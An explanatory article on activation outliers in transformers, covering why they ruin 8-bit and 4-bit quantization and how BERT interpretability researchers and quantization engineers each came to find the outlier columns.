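# Activation outliers in transformers: independent discovery by quantization engineers and interpretability researchers

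## What are activation outliers, and why do they damage quantized models?

Activation outliers are numbers inside a transformer, the neural network behind almost all current language models, that are tens or even thousands of times larger than the numbers around them. They appear in very few positions, often the same ones regardless of the text. They matter mostly because of quantization, which means storing or computing with fewer bits per number, for instance using 8-bit integers instead of 16-bit floating-point numbers. A few outliers are enough to badly damage the quantized model. *SmoothQuant* (Xiao, Lin et al., 2023) estimates that going from 16 bits to 8 can halve a model's memory use and nearly double the speed of its matrix multiplications.

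Researchers trying to understand BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, and engineers trying to compress it found activation outliers within a year of each other. The outliers appeared as a few strange coordinates, which made the model hard to compress. Methods that handle outliers now make large models cheaper to run. It is an open question how much of that saving would have happened without the researchers who mainly wanted to understand the models.

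### The table of numbers inside a transformer

A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector of fixed length. These vectors form a table called the hidden state, with one row per token and one column per dimension. BERT-base has 768 columns, and large models have thousands. Researchers also call a column a feature, a channel, or an embedding dimension. The entries in the table are activations, which the network computes anew for every input, whereas its weights stay fixed after training.

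The table keeps its shape from the first layer to the last. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between rows, and a feed-forward block, which works on each row separately. Neither block overwrites the table. Each computes a table of changes and adds it on:

$$H_{i+1} = H_i + F_i(\mathrm{Norm}(H_i))$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Because every step is an addition, whatever one block writes stays until another block subtracts it. A single huge number written early can therefore remain through most of the network. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced this in Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, where block 4 of 64 writes the extreme values and block 62 writes nearly the same values with the opposite sign.

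The "Norm" in the formula brings each row to a standard size. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the version that BERT uses. It subtracts the row's mean $\mu$, divides by the row's standard deviation $\sigma$, and then applies a learned scale and a learned bias to each column $j$:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)_j = \gamma_j\,\frac{x_j-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta_j$$

The scale $\gamma_j$ is the same for every token, so a large $\gamma_j$ enlarges column $j$ in every row. *Outlier Suppression* (2022), a paper on quantizing BERT-style models, shows that columns 308 and 381 of a BERT model stand out across almost all tokens after LayerNorm, and that the learned scale amplifies them.

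BERT normalizes the sum after each addition. Most later models normalize only the copy that a block reads, as in the formula for $H_{i+1}$, and don't change the stream itself, so extreme values persist there despite the many normalization layers. Many of these models also use RMSNorm, a simpler variant that doesn't subtract the mean or add a bias, and rescales each row of $d$ numbers to length $\sqrt{d}$.

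Inside an attention block, several heads work in parallel. From each row a head computes a query, a key and a value, and it combines them by the formula in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

An attention head multiplies queries by keys to score how relevant one token is to another. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head returns the weighted average of the values. A head therefore cannot give every token zero weight, and later explanations of outliers depend heavily on this constraint.

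### One large value in a row of small ones

The commonest way to squeeze such a table into integers is absmax quantization. Take the largest absolute value in the tensor (the array of numbers to be quantized), divide it by the largest integer available, and use the quotient as the step size:

$$\Delta = \frac{\max|X|}{2^{N-1}-1}, \qquad X_{\text{int}} = \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{X}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \hat{X} = \Delta\, X_{\text{int}}$$

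With $N = 8$ bits the denominator is 127, so the scale depends only on the maximum. Dettmers, lead author of LLM.int8(), an early 8-bit method for large models, gives a row of realistic values in a blog post. Five of them come out as follows with and without an outlier of −67 in the same row.

| Value | Integer, step 0.017 | Restored | Integer, step 0.53 | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | −6 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |
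| −0.23 | −14 | −0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 5 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.38 | −23 | −0.38 | −1 | −0.53 |
| −2.11 | −127 | −2.11 | −4 | −2.11 |
| −67 | absent | absent | −127 | −67.00 |

Without the outlier, the largest absolute value is 2.11, so the step is 2.11/127, or about 0.017, and every number stays accurate to two decimals. The outlier raises the step to 67/127, or about 0.53. Three of the five ordinary values then round to zero and a fourth is off by 40 percent. The fifth, −2.11, stays accurate only because it is almost exactly four steps from zero. Dettmers gives an average error of 0.12 for the full row of ten numbers, compared with 0.015 for a typical row with no outlier. The next layer then computes with these inaccurate numbers and adds its own rounding errors.

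Choosing a smaller range and clipping the outliers keeps the steps fine but distorts the large values, while a range wide enough for the outliers loses precision on the small ones. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2021) describe this trade-off in *Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization*. With ranges this uneven, no setting does well on both. The model also depends on the large values. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) set the columns that carry outliers to zero, and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 600 to 1,000 percent. Removing the same number of randomly chosen columns raised it by about 0.1 percent.

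Their measurements also show how the damage depends on model size. Plain 8-bit absmax quantization raised the perplexity of a model with 2.7 billion parameters from 14.43 to 15.11, which is tolerable. At 13 billion parameters, perplexity rose from 12.45 to 19.08, which made the model worse at predicting text than a quantized model a tenth its size. Size does not fully explain the damage, since perplexity also rose sharply in their smallest model, which has 125 million parameters. Weights are much easier to quantize than activations. Xiao and colleagues found them flat and evenly spread, and cite earlier work that rounded them to 8 or even 4 bits without losing accuracy.

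### Why not give each column its own scale?

Per-tensor scaling uses one step size for the whole table, per-token scaling uses one for each row, and per-channel scaling uses one for each column. If the outliers sit in a few columns, per-channel scaling appears to solve the problem, because those columns would get coarse steps and the rest would keep fine ones.

Per-channel scaling preserves accuracy in simulation. Xiao and colleagues compared the scaling methods on OPT-66B, an open 66-billion-parameter model from Meta, averaging accuracy over four standard language benchmarks. The 16-bit model scored 69.5 percent, and simulated per-channel scaling scored 69.4. Per-tensor scaling scored 33.1 percent. Per-token scaling did no better, at 32.9, because an outlier column has a large value in every row and so inflates every row's scale.

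The obstacle is arithmetic. A linear layer multiplies the activation table $X$ by a weight matrix $W$, so the output for token $t$ and output channel $o$ is a sum over all the columns $j$. If each token has a scale $a_t$ and each output channel of the weights has a scale $b_o$, both come out of the sum:

$$Y_{to} \approx a_t\, b_o \sum_j X^{\text{int}}_{tj}\, W^{\text{int}}_{jo}$$

The chip does the whole sum in fast integer arithmetic and rescales once at the end. Give each input column its own scale $s_j$ and the formula becomes

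$$Y_{to} \approx b_o \sum_j s_j\, X^{\text{int}}_{tj}\, W^{\text{int}}_{jo}$$

Now $s_j$ changes from term to term and has to stay inside the sum. With 4,096 columns, the chip must rescale 4,096 times for each output number instead of once. Bondarenko and colleagues set out this derivation in 2021, and *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) gives the same reason for calling per-channel activation scaling much harder to implement than per-channel weight scaling. Xiao and colleagues add that fast integer kernels run long unbroken sequences of multiply-and-add steps, and putting slower instructions in the middle loses the speed that quantization was meant to provide. The outliers line up along the one axis where integer hardware cannot scale efficiently, a problem that methods such as LLM.int8() and SmoothQuant were designed to work around.

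Newer chips have loosened the limit without removing it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 8-bit floating point with one scale per token for every 128 channels. Standard 8-bit matrix multiplication did not directly support this, so its engineers did the rescaling on the GPU's general-purpose cores, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes built-in support on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, which read one scale for each block of 16 or 32 numbers. The multiplication instruction applies these scales during the summation, according to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), whereas doing so in the integer kernels was too slow. An 8-bit scale shared by 32 numbers adds only a quarter of a bit to each.

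Floating-point formats also help, since their steps are finer near zero. *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026) counts about 18 doublings between the smallest and largest values of a common 8-bit format, but fewer than four in the 4-bit one. Outliers therefore cause damage again at 4 bits, even with block scales. *HiFA4* (2026), a 4-bit attention method for Ascend chips, documents a case in the attention keys where a learned normalization weight of about 34 raises one channel to a magnitude of about 155, which makes the steps coarser for the other channels in its group.

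### Columns and cells

The outliers described so far are outlier dimensions, which are columns whose entries are large for many tokens and in many layers. Papers often conflate them with a similar phenomenon called massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) distinguished the two in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. A massive activation is a single cell with an extreme value, in a fixed column and on one of a very few tokens.

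Dettmers and colleagues count a column as an outlier if it contains values of magnitude 6 or more in at least 25 percent of layers and for at least 6 percent of tokens. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, they found about 150,000 such values per input sequence, all in six columns. Sun, Chen and colleagues call a value massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median of its hidden state. In a short example from LLaMA2-7B, at most four of some 40,000 values meet this definition. They lie in columns 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first period or line break. The largest is about 2,600, while the median is 0.2. Setting these massive values to zero made the model's perplexity infinite.

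Both sets of thresholds are rules of thumb, but outlier dimensions and massive activations can occur separately. Sun, Chen and colleagues applied the column criterion to LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B and found 10 and 25 outlier dimensions, respectively, none of which contained a massive activation. Two models are too few to establish a general rule.

The difference matters for quantization because per-token scaling limits the damage from a massive activation but does nothing about an outlier dimension. With per-token scaling, a massive activation ruins the precision only of its own row, which belongs to an unimportant token. If the whole table shares a single scale, one massive activation ruins the precision of almost every value. At a maximum of 2,622, the 8-bit step in LLaMA2-7B would be about 20.6, and fewer than 400 of the 40,000 values would round to anything other than zero. The damage also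 depends on where in the network the rounding happens. Before the learned scale is applied, RMSNorm limits every entry to $\sqrt{d}$, or 64 in a model with 4,096 columns, so a quantizer placed after normalization doesn't have to represent the 2,622 found in the residual stream.

The terminology for the two phenomena is inconsistent. *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists the terms that various papers use, including those on DuQuant and PrefixQuant, two quantization methods from 2024. The list also includes *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An and colleagues, 2025), which uses one word for both phenomena.

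| Work | Large down a whole column | Extreme in a single cell |
|---|---|---|
| Sun, Chen and colleagues | outlier feature | massive activation |
| Chen, Lee and colleagues | channel-wise outlier | massive spike |
| DuQuant | normal outlier | massive outlier |
| PrefixQuant | channel-wise outlier | token-wise outlier |
| An and colleagues | outlier | outlier |

### How large they are in recent models

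Most of the classic measurements come from models released before 2024. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured 24 newer models from eight families. They ran the same 5,000 texts through each model and recorded the largest absolute activation anywhere in the network. The maxima ranged from 122 in Alibaba's small Qwen3.5-0.8B to 696,320 in Google's Gemma3-27B-it. The maximum was in the residual stream in 22 of the models. Twenty models met a version of the massive-activation criterion that compares each value with the median of its own row.

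A single 8-bit scale for the layer with that maximum in Gemma3-27B-it would have a step of nearly 5,500. In that layer, 99 percent of the values are below about 600, so at least 99 percent would round to zero.

Within a family, larger models usually have larger maximum activations, but the differences between families are far larger. Models of similar size can also differ widely. Qwen3-32B peaks at 35,328, while Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has nearly as many parameters but uses only a fraction of them for each token, peaks at 1,512. That comparison rests on very few pairs of models, and their training may have differed in other ways too.

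Chen, Tian and colleagues also ran a small rounding test on eight of the models, at one layer each. After absmax rounding to 8 bits, Qwen3.5-0.8B, which had the lowest peak, had a signal-to-noise ratio of 29 decibels, while most of the models with medium or high peaks had ratios of 10 to 14. Clipping the top 0.1 percent of values reduced the ratios for that second group to between 0.2 and 0.4 decibels, making the error about as strong as the signal. Two other Qwen3.5 models with low peaks still had far lower ratios than the 0.8B model, so the spread of the remaining values must matter as well as the maximum.

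### Three kinds of credit

Credit for making outliers manageable belongs to three kinds of discovery. The first is that outliers exist. The second is what engineers need to know to work around them. The arithmetic of scaling suggests that this includes the facts that the large values stay in a few fixed columns, recur from token to token, and cannot simply be discarded. The third is why training produces outliers, which might let a designer build a model that never develops them. Someone can discover that a column is large without knowing what to do about it, or repair a model without knowing why the column became large.

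Earlier work on activation outliers is hard to sort by field. Chen, Tian and colleagues divide it into an "interpretability" line and a "quantization" line, and they put LLM.int8(), a paper by Dettmers and colleagues about 8-bit matrix multiplication, at the head of the interpretability line. But they also write in an appendix that failures of low-bit inference first brought large activations into focus. Both descriptions are defensible, because Dettmers and colleagues studied what the outliers do inside the model in order to make quantization work.

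Interpretive analysis asks what an internal part of a model does or why it is there, and anyone can do it for any purpose, including a hardware company. Interpretability research is interpretive analysis whose main aim is to understand models. An engineer who plots activations to find out why a model's 8-bit version fails is doing interpretive analysis, and would presumably have done it even if interpretability research had never existed. The counterfactual credit due to interpretability research is the part of the gain that would have been missing, or would have come later, without it. That share could be large or close to zero, depending on the kind of knowledge.

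## What did researchers analysing BERT find, and when?

Researchers who analysed BERT mostly wanted to know what it had learned about language, and none of them was trying to make models more efficient. In 2019 they reported several oddities that now look like effects of outliers. One researcher described the outliers themselves in November 2020, and in May 2021 another group showed that removing them badly damages BERT's performance.

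### Symptoms, 2019

BERT's input includes a separator token at the end of each passage. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran 1,000 Wikipedia segments through BERT-base and recorded how each of its 144 attention heads distributed its attention. Some heads' attention followed grammatical relations, such as one in layer 8 that links direct objects to their verbs with 87 percent accuracy. But in layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the separators, which carry no meaning of their own. If heads spread their attention evenly, the two separators in a 128-token segment would get about 1/64 of it.

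Clark and colleagues suggested that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing to do, as "a sort of no-op". In the head that links objects to verbs, for example, words that aren't nouns mostly attend to the separator. The researchers also computed how much BERT's training loss changes when each attention weight changes slightly. From layer 5 onwards, small changes in attention to separators had almost no effect on the loss, as the no-op idea predicts. The separators don't seem to collect a summary of the passage for other heads to read, because they put over 90 percent of their attention on themselves and each other rather than attending to the whole passage. The study examined attention weights and did not measure the size of activations, so it did not reveal the outliers.

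Two other papers from 2019 examined the directions in which a model's vectors point. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, Gao, He and colleagues (2019) trained a transformer to translate English into German. They found that its word embeddings, the learned vectors for the words in its vocabulary, lay in a narrow cone, and almost every pair had a positive cosine similarity.

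Their explanation starts from how the model learns to predict words. Each training step pushes the embedding of the correct word towards the model's current hidden state and pushes every other word's embedding away. A rare word is almost never the correct one, so nearly every step pushes it away, and the rare words drift off together. Gao and colleagues proved this for the extreme case of a word that never occurs. Its embedding grows without limit if there is a direction $v$ with

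$$\langle v, h_i\rangle < 0 \quad\text{for every hidden state } h_i,$$

and such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden states (the smallest convex region containing them all) does not include the origin. They argue that layer normalization makes this nearly certain in practice.

To improve text generation, they added a penalty on the average similarity between embeddings, which improved perplexity by 2.0 points on a standard language modelling test and translation scores by about one point. Zhang, Gao and colleagues later proved, in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling*, that the cone can still form under certain conditions despite the penalty. The connection to activation outliers is loose because word embeddings are weights, not activations, but the suspicion that word frequency distorts a model's vectors carried over to outlier research.

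Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, moved the question to hidden states, which are activations. The paper asks how much a word's vector changes with its context in BERT, in OpenAI's GPT-2, and in ELMo, an older model that isn't a transformer. Answering that requires a baseline, namely how similar two random words are in layer $\ell$ of a model $f$:

$$A_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\cos\big(f_\ell(x), f_\ell(y)\big)\big]$$

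If vectors pointed evenly in all directions, $A_\ell$ would be 0. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer, where the vectors for any two words pointed in almost the same direction. This unevenness is called anisotropy. Ethayarajh described all words as occupying a narrow cone and suspected that anisotropy was inherent in building context into vectors, or at least a by-product of it.

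A single column of large values could also produce the "cone", and an average over whole vectors cannot rule this out. Suppose each vector has 768 entries, of which 767 vary independently around zero with a typical size of 1 and the last is always 30. The expected dot product of two such vectors is about 900 and the squared length of each is about 1,667, so their cosine similarity is about 0.54, even though they have nothing else in common. This can't be the full explanation, since ELMo was anisotropic too, but researchers could check for it just by looking at the columns one by one.

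### The same columns every time

*Catch the "Tails" of BERT* (Luo, 2020) reported that certain columns held the largest or smallest value in most of the vectors produced by BERT and RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT. Luo, who worked in the linguistics department at Uppsala University, ran 1,000 sentences from film reviews through the base version of each model and looked for patterns common to all the resulting vectors. In BERT, column 557 held the smallest value in 97 percent of more than 200,000 vectors. In RoBERTa, column 588 held the largest value in every vector and column 77 the smallest in 90 percent. Luo called these spikes "tails" and claimed to be the first to find them.

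Setting the spiked columns to zero made the vectors point in much more varied directions, and Luo concluded that the spikes were the major cause of anisotropy. The vectors also became very slightly better at representing meaning. On a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, accuracy rose from 67.5 to 68.5 percent for BERT and from 69.0 to 69.9 percent for RoBERTa. On a second test of word senses, BERT gained 0.3 points and RoBERTa gained none. These gains are too small to matter much, but they suggest that the spikes carry little information about word meaning.

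Luo posted the first version of the paper on 9 November 2020, and a revision of 30 November traces the spikes to the learned vector that BERT adds to each token to mark its position in the sequence. Only the vector for the first position has a large negative spike in column 557. In RoBERTa, column 588 holds the largest entry in 99.8 percent of the position vectors from the third position onwards. Luo then trained a linear classifier to predict a token's position from its hidden state, and measured each column's contribution by multiplying its value by its weight in the classifier. In nine of BERT's twelve layers, column 557 contributed most to recognising the first position in at least 88 percent of cases.

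The proposed mechanism is that LayerNorm blurs the positional signal and its learned scale then restores it. Because all tokens share one scale, every token would get the spike meant for the first. This seems incomplete, since a scale only enlarges what is already in the column. LayerNorm's learned bias seems more likely to spread a spike, because it adds the same amount to every token. The evidence for position as the cause became stronger in a third version, from May 2021, for which Luo and two co-authors trained RoBERTa-base from scratch without position vectors and found that the outliers disappeared.

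That same month, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), a group based mostly at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, described the columns in *BERT Busters*. They took a different approach, starting with pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero. Most people prune models to shrink them, but this group did it to find out which parts BERT depends on. Earlier studies had found that transformers tolerate a great deal of pruning.

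Kovaleva and colleagues looked for outliers in LayerNorm's parameters. For the last LayerNorm in each layer, they computed the mean and standard deviation of the 768 scales $\gamma_j$ and, separately, of the 768 biases $\beta_j$. They counted a column as an outlier dimension if its scale and its bias were both at least three standard deviations from their means in at least half of the layers. In the uncased version of BERT-base, which ignores capitalization, only columns 308 and 381 qualify. They lowered the threshold to two standard deviations for RoBERTa and required only a third of the layers for BERT-large.

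An outlier column can have an unusually large or small scale. In layer 9, column 308 has the highest scale of all 768 columns, at 1.62 against an average of 0.83. Column 381 has the lowest scale, at 0.26, but the highest bias. The scale and the bias both contribute, in proportions that vary from layer to layer. In a sample of Wikipedia text, up to 95 percent of tokens had abnormally large hidden-state values in the affected columns.

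Kovaleva and colleagues acknowledge Luo's work as independent and concurrent, although Luo's first version is about six months older. The two groups give different column numbers for BERT because they used different versions of it. For RoBERTa-base they used the same model, and the candidates in *BERT Busters* include columns 77 and 588, the two that Luo had found. One group searched activations and the other searched weights, so the agreement is good evidence that both had found something real. The column numbers are arbitrary, since two published copies of the same BERT-base configuration, trained separately, have their outliers in different places.

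### What breaks without them

To disable a column, Kovaleva and colleagues set its scale and bias to zero in every layer, which forces the column to zero for every token. In BERT-base, this changes 24 parameters per column, or 48 for both outliers, out of about 110 million. They measured the loss on BERT's original training task, guessing hidden words. As a control, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen ordinary columns and averaged the results over 1,000 draws.

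| Model | Loss, intact | Random columns disabled | Outlier columns disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 2.26 | 2.28 | 2.93 |
| BERT-medium | 2.00 | 2.04 | 3.21 |
| BERT-base | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| BERT-large | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 |
| Multilingual BERT | 1.93 | 1.96 | 6.92 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |

Assuming the usual natural logarithms, the rise in RoBERTa's loss from 1.99 to 7.85 means the typical probability the model gave the right word fell from about 1 in 7 to about 1 in 2,600. In a passage about the film *Ghostbusters* with six words hidden, the intact model recovered four and made plausible guesses at the other two. Without its outliers, it produced nonsense and also garbled words that were not hidden.

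The damage depends not only on the size of the unusual parameters but also on their lining up in the same column throughout the network. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the 24 largest scales anywhere in BERT-base, along with their biases, the loss rose only to 2.74. Choosing the 24 largest biases instead gave 3.42, compared with 4.53 for the two outlier columns. Disabling the outliers in the first or last layer alone had little effect, and the loss rose as they disabled them in more layers.

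Next they fine-tuned BERT-base, meaning they trained it further, on tasks from the GLUE benchmark of language understanding. They disabled both outliers after fine-tuning in one set of runs and before it in another. The table gives the change in points for eight of the tasks.

| Task | Intact score | Random pair disabled after | Outliers disabled after | Outliers disabled before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
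| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 88.8 | 0.0 | −44.1 | −1.6 |
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 56.8 | −0.5 | −32.3 | −2.9 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 84.1 | +0.3 | −27.9 | −1.4 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 92.5 | +0.1 | −20.8 | −1.7 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 89.8 | +0.1 | −13.0 | −0.7 |
| Question and answer (QNLI) | 90.6 | 0.0 | −12.2 | −2.3 |
| Inference, small set (RTE) | 61.7 | +0.5 | −10.0 | −0.7 |
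| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 87.2 | −1.1 | −8.6 | −1.1 |

The good scores in the last column, where BERT was fine-tuned without its outliers, don't prove that the model has repaired its general knowledge of language. Kovaleva and colleagues had expected a strong recovery, because even a BERT that starts from random weights can be fine-tuned to do fairly well on these tasks.

Luo removed the spikes and found that the vectors got slightly better, which seems to conflict with what Kovaleva and colleagues found. But Luo zeroed the columns in vectors taken out of the model, so no later layer had to compute with the altered numbers, whereas Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed them at every layer of the running model. The next layer can rely on a column that is useless for comparing the meanings of two words.

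Other transformers behaved much like BERT. Disabling two columns raised the loss from 4.8 to 8.1 in ELECTRA and from 5.2 to 8.4 in XLNet, both alternatives to BERT from the same period. GPT-2 was the least sensitive. Disabling one column raised its loss from 3.0 to 3.2, though disabling six multiplied its perplexity by more than 300. Kovaleva and colleagues also trained a BERT-medium from scratch to see how the outliers form. The scales and biases began to diverge after about 50,000 steps, around the time the model's predictions started to improve, but the experiment couldn't show whether one caused the other.

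### Similarity scores and word frequency

By September 2021 the analysts had started to treat outliers as a fault in their own instruments. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, asked whether cosine similarity reveals anything about a transformer's vectors at all. The cosine of two vectors $u$ and $v$ is a sum over columns, so they could split it up and see what each column $i$ adds:

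$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

One column accounted for 88 percent of the average similarity across 500,000 random pairs of tokens in BERT's layer 11, 76 percent in GPT-2's last layer, and over 99 percent in XLNet's layer 11. In Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, the top column accounted for 3 percent. Between one and five columns, which Timkey and van Schijndel called rogue dimensions, produced nearly all of the cone that Ethayarajh had measured in transformers. Removing only the top column from BERT's layer 11 almost completely changed which pairs of tokens counted as similar. The new scores explained under 5 percent of the variance in the old ones.

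Timkey and van Schijndel also tested whether models need these columns. In GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the dominant columns barely changed the models' predictions. This result is compatible with *BERT Busters*, because they disabled a column in only one layer at a time, and only in the last four layers. *BERT Busters* had also reported that disabling the outliers in the last layer alone does little harm. The newer result therefore provides little evidence about the effect of damaging a column throughout the network.

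The rogue columns responded strongly to full stops and to whichever token came first, the same kinds of token that carry massive activations in LLaMA2-7B. To correct for these columns, Timkey and van Schijndel subtracted each column's mean and divided by its standard deviation before comparing vectors. The similarity scores then matched human judgments of word similarity better in every layer of every model except BERT's early layers. They wanted existing tools to work for interpretability research, but they said that perhaps the most important next step was to design models that never develop such columns. They suggested that the similarity penalty of Gao and colleagues might help.

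Researchers proposed different explanations for why the columns form. Luo had pointed to position, and Kovaleva and colleagues had pointed to LayerNorm. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) proposed word frequency in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*. Rogers had also co-written *BERT Busters*, and the new paper first replicates its result over five fine-tuning runs. Removing BERT-base's two outliers lowered its score on the MNLI inference task from 84.5 to 58.4 percent, while removing two random columns did not change it.

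Puccetti and colleagues found that a token's value in the outlier columns correlates with how often that token occurs in BERT's training text. For column 381, the correlation peaks in layers 4 to 6, where removing the column also does the most damage. Column 308 fits this pattern less well, because its correlation is strongest in the early layers but the damage from removing it comes in the late ones. They also linked the outliers to attention. In an example from layer 10, most tokens attended to a few special tokens and punctuation marks, and this pattern vanished when the outliers were removed. This connects the outliers to the separator tokens that Clark and colleagues had puzzled over three years earlier.

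To test for a cause, Puccetti and colleagues trained BERT-medium three times from the same starting weights, each time on differently prepared text. The first text had a separator after every sentence, the second had about a tenth as many separators, and the third had random rare tokens in place of half the occurrences of common ones.

| Training text | MNLI accuracy, intact | Worst outlier removed |
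|---|---|---|
| Separator after every sentence | 79.6 | 66.9 |
| About a tenth as many separators | 79.2 | 47.4 |
| Common tokens thinned out | 76.8 | 74.4 |

Flattening the frequencies nearly removed the model's dependence on any single column. Still, the title's "driven by frequency" is a strong claim to base on one training run per condition. Flattening also damaged the text, and the model trained on it was worse overall, so it may have had less performance to lose. Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The second row also fits the claim poorly, since making the separator rarer made the worst outlier more harmful. They attribute this to the model having only one damaging outlier and depending on it more. They also found outliers in an image-recognition transformer but none in models trained on proteins or audio, which they attribute to the tiny vocabularies of the protein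 and audio models. On the disagreement with Luo, they concluded that position and LayerNorm may both play a part.

### What a quantization engineer could have learned

*BERT Busters* (May 2021) contained most of the facts an engineer would have needed to diagnose a failing 8-bit BERT. The large values sit in the same two or three columns at every layer and for nearly every token. The model needs these columns to work. They can be found from the LayerNorm parameters with a few lines of code and no test data. Their positions differ between separately trained copies of the same model, so a fixed list of column numbers would be useless.

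Luo's paper describes the columns correctly, but reading it alone could have misled the same engineer, because its experiments make the columns look safe to delete. *BERT Busters* corrects that by showing the losses that result from zeroing them. However, zeroing a column is harsher than anything a sensible quantizer would do to it, so those losses don't predict the effect of rounding or clipping.

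*All Bark and No Bite* comes closest to describing the quantization problem. It reports that one column in XLNet's last layer averages 180, while the other columns average about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. Absmax rounding to 8 bits would need a step of at least 180/127, or about 1.4. That is nearly twice the standard deviation of the other columns, so most of the other values would round to zero. Timkey and van Schijndel gave the figures to explain a distorted similarity score and had no reason to calculate the rounding step. Their remedy, rescaling each column separately, is close to per-channel scaling.

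None of these papers gave engineers reason to expect that plain 8-bit rounding would become ruinous at 13 billion parameters. The largest models in *BERT Busters* have a few hundred million parameters, and GPT-2, the one most like today's language models, seemed the least fragile. The competing explanations (position, LayerNorm, frequency) also gave little practical guidance on training a good model without outliers. Removing position vectors or scrambling the training text gives some evidence about causes, but it doesn't produce a model anyone would deploy.

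None of the analysis papers from before 2022 connects outliers to quantization. *BERT Busters* comes closest, but it only mentions Q8BERT, an 8-bit version of BERT from 2019, as one example of compression research. It suggests future work on sabotage of deployed models, pruning, and weight initialization. For initialization, Kovaleva and colleagues wondered whether encouraging outliers from the start might speed up training or improve the model, which is roughly the opposite of what someone building an 8-bit model would want. In 2022, Puccetti and colleagues named quantization as a practical reason to study outliers, citing Bondarenko and colleagues and Dettmers and colleagues, who had come to the problem from the engineering side.

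## Did quantization engineers find the outliers on their own?

Bondarenko and colleagues, engineers at Qualcomm AI Research, traced BERT's 8-bit failures to a few columns, which they very probably found without help from the researchers analysing BERT. They published the diagnosis in September 2021, four months after *BERT Busters* and ten months after the first version of Luo's paper, so they could have read both. The way they searched is the best evidence that they didn't need to, and their reference list is weaker evidence for the same conclusion.

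### Outliers in quantization before 2021

Quantization engineers had dealt with outliers for years, mostly in convolutional networks, which process images. They generally used the word for values in the thin tails of a bell-shaped distribution. *Improving Neural Network Quantization without Retraining using Outlier Channel Splitting* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2019) describes clipping as the standard remedy. TensorRT, NVIDIA's commercial tool for running networks on GPUs, already clipped activations when it converted models to 8 bits. The paper also describes a 2018 method by Park and colleagues that kept about 3 percent of values at high precision and rounded the rest to 4 bits. This method worked for many image networks but needed specially designed chips.

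Zhao and colleagues proposed splitting instead. If channel $m$ of a layer's input contains an outlier, the engineer duplicates the channel and halves both copies:

$$x_m W_m = \frac{x_m}{2}\,W_m + \frac{x_m}{2}\,W_m$$

The output stays the same, but the largest value the quantizer has to represent is halved. The same method can halve weights instead of activations, and it worked well there. With 5-bit weights, the image classifier Inception-V3 reached 54.0 percent accuracy after about 2 percent of its channels were split, compared with 40.5 percent for the best clipping method. For activations, splitting barely helped, as these accuracies with 6-bit activations show.

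| Treatment of activations | ResNet-50 | Inception-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| No quantization | 76.1 | 75.9 |
| Plain rounding | 62.6 | 51.6 |
| Splitting channels chosen in advance | 63.3 | 51.5 |
| Best clipping method | 73.5 | 69.6 |
| Splitting channels chosen afresh for each image | 74.6 | 71.7 |

Zhao and colleagues concluded that the best channel to split varies from input to input. The last row shows their test of this idea, in which the method is given each image's activations beforehand. This version beat clipping, but no practical system could work that way. Their explanation may be incomplete, because choosing the channels once for a whole batch of 128 images still gave 73.3 and 70.3 percent. The rule for choosing channels in advance may also have been poor, because it counted how many fairly large values each channel held, whereas the quantization step depends on the single largest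 value.

In a transformer, the same few columns have large values for almost every input, so an engineer can choose them in advance. Experience with image networks gave little reason to expect this. By 2021, the ideas of outliers and of treating them separately were old, but the fixed positions were new. Engineers have since returned to splitting for language models. *Bit-by-Bit* (2026) splits a small subset of input channels with outlier activations, and credits the method to Zhao and colleagues.

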